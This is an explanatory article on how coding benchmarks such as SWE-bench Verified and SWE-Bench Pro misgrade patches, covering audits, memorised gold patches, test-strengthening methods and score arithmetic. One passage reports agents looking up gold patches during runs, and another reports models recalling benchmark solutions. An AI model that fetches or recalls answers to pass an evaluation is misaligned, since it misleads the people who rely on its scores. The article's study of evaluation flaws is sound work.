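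In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, a user noticed that a text-processing tool, `TfidfVectorizer`, ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to phase out the setting, although a developer could also have made it work. Their test checks for a warning with an exact message, including the version in which the setting will disappear. As OpenAI pointed out in 2024, the maintainers arrived at this wording in a discussion that the agent can't read. To pass, an agent would have to choose the same solution and guess the wording of the warning.

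Tests can also require an arbitrary return value or cover code outside the issue. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of each from Django. In django-16667, a date field crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day, and a patch only has to stop the crash to resolve the issue. The test requires the field to return the text `"0-0-0"`. It rejects a patch that returns the submitted values, even though the field already does that for other invalid dates. In django-13794, the `add` template filter should join an ordinary string to a lazy string, whose value Django computes only when needed. One of the tests bypasses the filter and adds two lazy integers with `+`. A patch that repairs only the filter resolves the issue but fails this test.

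### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after an audit in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI gives the results as percentages, so the task counts below are calculated from those.

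| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has the first fault. It concerns pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The gold patch put part of this work in a new function, `get_annotation`, and the updated test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent chooses another name or doesn't need a separate function, the import fails and every test in the file counts as failed, even if the diagrams are right, as with `to_bool` in attrs. SWE-bench's filter for such tasks, which looked for missing-name errors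 on the base version, missed this one.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the task description contains only one. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The described issue is that the function left out the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 17² and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0. An agent can fix this by adding 0 to the results in such cases. However, the pull request resolved all three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

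OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4%), but it chose those tasks because o3 kept failing them, and over-strict tests are one cause of failure. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500-task benchmark. The full share could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of their tests may require a detail that o3 happened to get right. Wu and colleagues note that researchers can learn how grading goes wrong from a sample chosen for failure, but need a representative sample to estimate how often it goes wrong across a benchmark.

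Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave the models each issue and its test patch, but not the repository or the gold patch, and asked whether the fail-to-pass tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write from the issue. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. They also tried the method on tasks that earlier reviews had classified, and it flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with over-strict tests and 4 of the 94 with sound ones.

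Across SWE-bench Verified, the models flagged 117 tasks (23%). The figure is approximate because the accuracy check used only clear cases and the models could not see existing code that might have settled a detail. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. A sample of tasks chosen because models fail them will therefore contain a much higher proportion of over-strict tests than the whole benchmark.

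### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended five months earlier. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered these. In one, agents inspected the repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

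The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the February figure, these are percentages of the whole benchmark, but the 445 unflagged tasks were counted as sound.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts all cause false rejections. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the OpenLibrary project that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

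Low-coverage tests do the opposite and let incomplete patches pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the 731 tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The filter may have missed other tasks with such tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests produce few failures.

Other reviews of the same tasks reached broadly similar figures. One developer who independently audited the whole public set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous issues or narrow tests. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35%, but the researchers could not measure false alarms because they had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound.

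Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, in effect replied in October 2026 with SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), more than twice the share that OpenAI had judged broken. But in 247 of the 480, the main defect was in the grading software or the environment. In 141, the tests required something the instructions didn't state, and in another 15 they contradicted the instructions.

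| Review | What it counted | Tasks out of 731 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | Broken for any reason | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken for any reason | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject a reasonable fix | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Main defect was an unstated or contradictory requirement | 156 | 21% |

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't compare OpenAI's judgements with the others task by task, or exclude the tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

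### How models scored 80% with 30% of tasks broken

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks) in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI's figures give a minimum for how many it passed.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks not judged broken | 531 | 482 |
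| Broken tasks the model must have passed (587 minus the row above) | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with low coverage as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Broken tasks with other faults that it must have passed | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests explain part of the result, because they make a task easier. But to get that result, a model that passed all of those tasks and every task not judged broken would still have had to pass 26 to 36 tasks with other faults.

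Some correct patches pass an over-strict test. An agent may choose the required name or value because it is the usual one, or because similar code in the repository suggests it. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged and 88% of the other tasks. Agents can also look up the gold patch during a run, as Cursor and CAIS found, or remember it from training.

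### Memorised gold patches

SWE-bench's repositories are public, so a model may have been trained on a task's gold patch. An over-strict test then gives that model an advantage over one that works out its own correct solution, because it may have memorized the detail the test requires.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes describe the change, so the model could have learned about it without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information about the project's later history that the task description did not contain.

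To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could change its approach after each answer. For the strongest results, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published. Given only the ID of a task about Django usernames, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected text pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file and function that an Astropy patch had changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.

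OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact gold patch for django-11451, but the published transcript shows a small and important difference. The task was to avoid a database query when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5.2 recalled the two new lines correctly:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The gold patch puts the added lines after the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field, but GPT-5.2 put them before that code. Its version could reject every login on a site where people log in by email address. GPT-5.2 had described its answer as approximate and from memory, and an agent with access to the repository might have noticed the mistake. Still, the example shows that a model can remember the text of a fix but not how it works.

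OpenAI published examples of memorisation but not rates. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tried to measure how common it is. Human experts gave each model a task's ID and revealed the issue a piece at a time, without showing any code. For every model, the paper reports clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have worked out from general knowledge of the project. In more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled specific content from the patch or the tests.

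The researchers then disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code without changing its behaviour. Resolution rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. To check whether the disguises had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers also applied them to tasks created after the models' release. The agents had to do more work on those tasks, but their resolution rates did not fall. This suggests that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on familiarity with the original code, although the experiment doesn't separate memory of the gold patches from general knowledge of the projects. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled the right file path in up to 76% of SWE-bench cases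 and up to 53% of cases from elsewhere.

Memorisation probably explains less of the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it checked that benchmark for contamination, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. But a model can pass some over-strict tests by remembering just one name or message. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5, and Anthropic acknowledged when it announced Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some of the benchmark's problems.

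Comparing the text of generated and gold patches can detect wholesale copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a different coding benchmark, reports that agents' successful solutions shared little text with the human ones. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a text comparison would not reveal that an agent had remembered a single parameter such as `edit_only`.

### Stating the missing details

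The most direct remedy is to tell the agent what the tests require. Deng and colleagues tried this by including written requirements and interfaces in SWE-Bench Pro, but Dan and colleagues still found unstated requirements in 141 tasks.

One of those tasks came from vuls, a security scanner that had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions required the scanner to use an application's folder name if it couldn't read the application's own name. Two agent set-ups followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the gold patch removes `.app`. Once the instructions mentioned this, all five systems that the researchers compared solved the task, which none had solved before.

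Dan and colleagues had a second engineer check each repair of this kind by writing a solution from the revised instructions alone, having seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the project's audits had flagged, or about two hours per task.

More detailed instructions can also give away the solution. The original instructions for one task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, specified the function to edit and the block of error-handling code to change. The revised version describes only which error the application should report. If a test depended on the particular way the developer wrote the gold patch, Dan and colleagues discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the answer. Even when the instructions don't reveal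 the answer, naming every function and parameter leaves the agent less of the design to work out.

### Making tests independent of the implementation

An evaluator can instead change the tests to check only what the issue requires. For pylint-4551, a test could generate a diagram and look for the type hint, without importing `get_annotation`. Dan and colleagues chose not to loosen hidden tests to fit the instructions, arguing that this would change what the benchmark measures.

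Aggarwal and Hu measured how well loosening the tests works. They took 2,186 patches that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test on a flagged task but no pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests for those 108 tasks to remove requirements that the issue left open. The researchers accepted a rewritten test suite only if it still failed on the base version and passed with the gold patch and with other patches that had already solved the task. The model produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

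Some of those patches may be wrong, since a looser test can accept incorrect patches as well as correct ones. To estimate this effect, the researchers had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. It produced acceptable tests for 76 of them, and 120 of the 417 patches that had failed (29%) then passed. Most of the 120 came from five tasks. In four of these, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had been right to reject them. Some rewrites of flagged tests were also too loose. A test for pylint should have checked for a particular file path, but the rewritten version would accept a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

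Benchmark builders can avoid inheriting over-strict tests by writing the tasks and tests themselves. DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks with hand-written tests that check observable behaviour, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Datacurve compared it with SWE-Bench Pro by drawing 30 random tasks from each and running ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model judged whether each patch really solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports these error rates:

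| Benchmark | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Datacurve was assessing its own product, and another judge might disagree with the language model's verdicts, but the gap is large. The main drawback is the labour involved, because people have to write each task and its tests, whereas SWE-bench's builders could collect thousands of pull requests automatically.

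New tasks can also be ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts omit at least one requirement that the reference solution meets but most of the successful models skip. In the two cases that the paper examines closely, every attempt passed the official tests, so the ambiguity caused no false rejections. Tightening the tests to match the reference solution would make them reject correct code.

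Language models can reduce the labour of writing tests, but the tests they write are often too strict. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for DeepSWE tasks accepted only 34% of the patches that had passed the official tests. Its tests for SWE-bench Multilingual accepted 79%.

### Using several reference solutions

An evaluator can also look for over-strict tests by running the official tests on several correct patches instead of one. If a patch known to be correct fails a test, the test requires something the task doesn't. The evaluator can loosen or remove that test before grading any agents.

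Suppose a fraction *q* of all correct patches would fail a certain test. If the evaluator has *m* additional correct patches, written independently, the chance that at least one exposes the problem is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If a test rejects 20% of correct patches, one additional correct patch has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, five have a 67% chance, and ten have an 89% chance.

It is hard to establish that the additional patches are correct without relying on the tests in question. Lu and colleagues labelled their patches by the official tests, so a patch that a test wrongly rejects is labelled incorrect and can't be used to reveal the test's fault. An evaluator needs people to judge at least some of the rejected patches, which brings back the disagreements and undecided cases of manual review.

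Patches from different agents may not be independent. In Aggarwal and Hu's accuracy check, both models flagged four tasks that earlier evidence had marked as sound, including one whose test requires an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions had passed those tests, apparently because agents tend to make the same choices. Running the tests on more agents' patches would rarely have exposed those requirements, even though a human developer might reasonably have chosen differently.

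## How grading errors change scores and rankings

Weak tests raise an agent's measured resolution rate and over-strict tests lower it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out. A score can therefore be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Grading errors can also reverse the ranking of two agents if they favour one over the other.

### True and measured success

Let *q* be the share of an agent's patches that are correct. The harness accepts a correct patch with probability *A* and an incorrect one with probability *B*, so a perfect harness would have *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. Correct patches that pass make up *qA* of the total, and incorrect patches that pass make up (1 − *q*)*B*. The measured resolution rate is their sum:

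*P* = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*B*

If *q* = 0.60, *A* = 0.90 and *B* = 0.20, then *P* = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. For 100 patches, the verdicts look like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The 100 verdicts include eight false acceptances and six false rejections. These 14 errors make the score only two points too high, because the false rejections offset six of the false acceptances.

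Removing only one kind of error can make the score less accurate. If better tests caught all eight false acceptances but the six false rejections remained, the score would fall from 62% to 54%, which is six points too low. Studies that add tests usually rerun only the patches that passed the old ones, so their corrected scores can only go down.

Solving the equation for *q* gives the true rate:

*q* = (*P* − *B*) ÷ (*A* − *B*)

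With the numbers above, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60. This result depends heavily on *B*, which evaluators rarely know. If *B* were 0.10, the same score of 62% would mean a true rate of 65%, and if *B* were 0.30, it would mean 53%. Audits that count faulty tasks, such as those by OpenAI, don't supply *A* or *B*, because a faulty task still grades some patches correctly.

### How a ranking can reverse

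Suppose a second agent is better than the first, with 65% of its patches correct. The harness again accepts 90% of its correct patches but only 5% of its incorrect ones.

| Agent | Truly correct (*q*) | *A* | *B* | Measured (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 62.0% |
| Y | 65% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 60.3% |

Agent X ranks first, although agent Y solves more tasks. *B* can differ between them even on the same tests, because it also depends on the mistakes each agent makes. Many of an agent's wrong patches will pass if they tend to handle only the example in the issue, while almost any test will catch an agent's failures if they usually crash the program. *A* can also differ, because an agent that has memorized details of the gold patches will pass more of the over-strict tests.

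If *A* and *B* are the same for both agents, the measured gap between them is

*P*₁ − *P*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*A* − *B*)

The ranking is then correct as long as *A* is larger than *B*, but grading errors shrink the gaps between scores. With *A* = 0.90 and *B* = 0.20, a true lead of 5 points would appear as 3.5 points.

### UTBoost's new tests and parser repairs

UTBoost (Yu et al., 2025) generates more tests to look for false acceptances. Its test generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the official test patch and an outline of the project's folders, and GPT-4o picks the three files where new tests would fit best. The model then narrows the location to particular classes or functions, then to particular lines, and writes tests for that place from the surrounding code. The researchers requested 61 versions per task, most of them at high randomness settings to make the tests more varied. The cost averaged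 $1.60 per task.

Researchers ran new tests on the gold patch and on every generated patch that had passed the official tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the official tests were inadequate.

One such task was to make `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn, handle missing data. In the official test, every incomplete point lacks both its *x* and its *y* value. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately, which works in that case. But if a point lacks only its *x* value, the lists end up with different lengths and the patch raises an error. UTBoost generated a test with one missing *x*, which the gold patch passes and the agent's patch fails.

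Yu and colleagues also repaired the log parsers and corrected the saved test lists. They applied both improvements to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that focuses on self-contained bug fixes.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Accepted patches that the new tests rejected | 170 | 92 |
| Accepted patches rejected after the parser repair | 64 | 79 |
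| All newly rejected patches, each counted once | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed place | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Parser errors affected more than half of the tasks, but fixing them changed few verdicts. On SWE-bench Lite, most of the patches that the parser fixes exposed also failed the new tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the parser fixes and the new tests caught only two of the same patches, so neither method could have replaced the other.

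On SWE-bench Verified, the 169 rejections lowered scores only slightly, by an average of fewer than four patches per agent, or about 0.75 percentage points. They still changed the top of the ranking. Amazon Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but it lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

Most of the other ranking changes on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence of which agent is better. Three of the swaps were between agents with identical original scores, and the largest lead to reverse was 0.4 points, or two tasks. UTBoost needs at least one accepted patch to compare with the gold patch, so it could not test the 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that no agent had solved.

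### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

*SWE-ABS* (2026), co-written by UTBoost researchers Yu and He, uses a more aggressive method than UTBoost. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the official tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases. It then reviews those tests and loosens any that impose requirements found only in the gold patch, such as an exact error message or a particular order of results.

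Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the new tests don't run some of those lines, the model writes tests that do. A test can run a line without checking its result, so a further stage uses wrong patches.

In that stage, the model writes up to two mutant patches per task, each meant to pass the official tests but behave wrongly. A majority vote of three language-model judgements determines whether a mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes the tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it. On a sample of 100 mutants, the automatic labels matched human labels 98% of the time.

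In one Astropy task, the issue asked Astropy to ignore case when reading a type of data file in which `NO` marks a missing value. The gold patch accepts any capitalization of `NO`, while a mutant accepts only `NO` and `no`. The official tests use only those two forms, so both patches pass, but the mutant would fail a test that uses `No`.

The wrong patches contributed more to the drop in scores than the coverage measurements did. The tests from the first step alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for unexecuted lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests based on mutants increased it to 14.6.

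### The 53 tasks with over-strict new tests

The new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks still required details specific to the gold patch. One of these tasks came from pytest, the Python test runner, which crashed while displaying certain binary values. The gold patch shortens the displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required at most 42. The issue sets no limit, and pytest's usual limit is 240, so the test would reject a correct patch that kept the usual limit.

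After revising or removing such assertions, the researchers ran the tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the official ones. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. *SWE-ABS* also reports results both without new tests for the 53 tasks and from UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average drop in percentage points |
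|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 |
| SWE-ABS with revised tests for the 53 tasks | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 |

Even after the revision, the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or about 9.5 per task, compared with 3.8 per task for the other 447. The official tests for the 53 tasks may have been unusually weak, but some of the revised tests may also still be too strict. Excluding these tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, which is the safer figure to quote, though it still depends on the researchers' judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair.

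The paper calls 53 out of 500 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%. This is a share of tasks, not of correct patches, so it doesn't give a value for *A*.

Two researchers manually checked 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed only part of the problem. Most of the rest mishandled data types or boundary values. The researchers had no category for correct patches, so their check can't show how often the new tests were wrong.

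Some of the errors are beyond dispute. One agent changed how Sphinx prints Python expressions and turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The paper's opening example, a Django task about passing a database password to another program, is less clear. Twenty-five patches fail the new test because they don't convert a numeric password to text. The official tests use only text passwords. According to the paper's summary, the issue asks for a different way to pass the password and doesn't mention numeric ones, so a cautious reviewer might consider the correctness of those 25 patches undecided.

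The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the tests. GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each wrote tests for 50 tasks, and each model's tests rejected patches on 31 of them. The average drop was 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

The researchers also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The new tests rejected patches on 97 of them and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. They conclude that hard tasks can have weak tests too. The sample left out every task that no agent had solved, so the result does not show that SWE-Bench Pro's tests are weaker than those of SWE-bench Verified.

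### Changes in the SWE-bench Verified ranking

All 30 agents changed rank after SWE-ABS strengthened the tests. These were some of the larger changes:

| Agent | Original score | New score | Drop in percentage points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 17.2 | 7 → 18 |
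| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 10.8 | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 10.6 | 20 → 11 |
| Warp, June 2025 version | 71.0% | 52.6% | 18.4 | 26 → 30 |

The number of agents that changed rank is a poor measure of disruption. UTBoost's tests moved 24 of the 30 while lowering scores by only 0.7 points, because many agents were almost level. Spearman's rank correlation is more informative because it takes account of how far each agent moved:

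ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an agent's old and new rank, and *n* is the number of agents. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's, or 0.86 if the 53 tasks are excluded. The SWE-ABS paper's appendix gives 0.79 instead of 0.82, while the ranks in its full table give 0.83. By any of these figures, the new order resembles the old one, but an agent's exact rank is unreliable.

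The original scores of the 30 agents span only 8.4 points, and the drops range from 10.6 to 18.4, so reordering was almost inevitable. Some of the reordering is probably due to chance. If every accepted patch had the same one-in-five probability of rejection, the drops would still vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The actual standard deviation is 2.0, so chance could explain roughly half of the variance. The rest suggests that *B* differs between agents.

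These results also give a rough value for *B*. The new rejections lowered the 30 agents' average solve rate from 73.6% to 59.0%. If every new verdict is right and the official tests never rejected a correct patch, 41.0% of the agents' attempts were wrong, and the official tests accepted about 36% of those. If some of the new tests are too strict, this estimate is too high.

### Removing every patch that differs from the gold patch

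An evaluator could also discard every patch that behaves differently from the gold patch in a test, whether or not the difference is an error. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would change the scores of the three tools they studied. Learn-by-Interact originally led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but it had more differing patches.

| Tool | Original score | Differing patches | Score without them |
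|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-by-Interact | 60.2% | 97 | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 72 | 38.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7.2 | | 2.2 |

Removing all of these patches overcorrects, since the manual review found only 22 of 77 clearly incorrect. If that rate applied equally to both tools, removing only the clearly incorrect patches would lower Learn-by-Interact to about 54.7% and OpenHands to about 48.9%, a gap of 5.8 points. Each tool also had seven patches that PatchDiff missed but that failed the full developer suite. Removing those would lower both scores by another 1.4 points without changing the gap.

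The assumption of equal rates matters a lot here. The review's published results don't break down the 77 patches by tool, so they don't show whether Learn-by-Interact's extra differences were errors or valid alternatives.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve's May 2026 audit examined rejected patches as well as accepted ones, unlike UTBoost and SWE-ABS. VentureBeat reported error rates for SWE-Bench Pro of 8.5% for wrong patches accepted and 24% for correct patches rejected. In a short summary, Datacurve itself gives "8% false positives and 25% false negatives" without saying what they are percentages of.

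The estimated true rate depends heavily on the denominator used for the error figures. If 8.5% is a share of the incorrect patches and 24% is a share of the correct ones, then *B* = 0.085 and *A* = 0.76. An agent with a measured score of 30% would then have a true rate of (0.30 − 0.085) ÷ (0.76 − 0.085), or about 32%. If both figures are shares of all verdicts, the true rate would be 30 − 8.5 + 24, or 45.5%.

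The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of attempts suggests, because each task was attempted 30 times and a single over-strict test could cause up to 30 false rejections. Datacurve also has a commercial interest beyond its own benchmark, since it sells code data to AI developers, according to Ge and Lee in *High quality code data to train foundation models*. The audit is reasonable evidence that false rejections were common on SWE-Bench Pro, but its percentages are too uncertain to correct scores with.

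### What to report with a score

Score reports should include the number of tasks covered and identify the ones left out. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358. On all 500, it would score between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That range is wider than many gaps between scores on the leaderboard.

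Wu and colleagues suggest recording five kinds of information about how an evaluator reached a verdict:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Where the tests came from, and which tests, results or reference code the agent could see while working |
| Scope | Which behaviours the tests check, including regressions |
| Expected results | Whether they come from developers, the gold patch or a model, and whether that model also wrote the patches |
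| Execution | Versions of the harness and libraries, the tests selected, and any skips, errors, time-outs and reruns |
| Judgement | The rules for deciding correctness, the inputs that exposed errors, and any disputed or undecided cases |

They also warn against combining error rates that have different denominators. The SWE-ABS result, for instance, can be stated as 19.8% of accepted patches, 14.6 points of the resolution rate, or about 36% of incorrect patches.

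To estimate the true rate without knowing *A* or *B*, an evaluator can have people review a random sample of each agent's accepted patches and another of its rejected ones. If a share *w* of the accepted patches turns out to be wrong and a share *r* of the rejected ones turns out to be correct, then

*q* = *P*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *P*)*r*

For agent X, *w* is 8 ÷ 62, or 12.9%, and *r* is 6 ÷ 38, or 15.8%, which again gives 60%. Reviewing 100 patches from each group would give a margin of error of about five points at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect a badly inflated score, but not to separate two agents that are two points apart. Undecided patches widen the range.

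A report comparing two agents should also give the number of tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose one agent solves ten more of the 500 tasks than the other. The lead is unlikely to be luck if that agent solved ten tasks the other missed and missed none the other solved. It could easily be due to chance if the agent solved 60 tasks the other missed and missed 50 the other solved. The report should also state how many runs it averages and how much the score varied between them.

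## How test verdicts compare with maintainers' judgement

A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a generated patch that passes every official test. Sometimes the patch has a functional fault, meaning it doesn't do its job or breaks something else. In other cases the code works but is hard to read, duplicates existing code, or lacks documentation. Better tests could catch more of the functional faults but few of the other problems.

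### METR's study of patches that passed SWE-bench

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four active maintainers review 296 generated patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, which together account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all had passed the official tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

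The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. The projects' usual automated checks don't run on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write proper ones.

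METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. As a control, it mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that some patches were by humans, but not that the human patches were the accepted fixes. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old change or recognise the style of AI-written code.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches. METR therefore reports the agents' results both unadjusted and divided by 0.68, which puts the gold patches at 100%. For each version, it gives the average gap between the tests' and maintainers' results. The approximate averages below follow from those two gaps.

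| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Agents, relative to the gold patches | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the generated patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the gold patches. The adjusted gap was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of that variation may come from how strict each reviewer was.

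A failing test result was much more reliable than a passing one. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The observed rate is lower than audits of over-strict tests would suggest.

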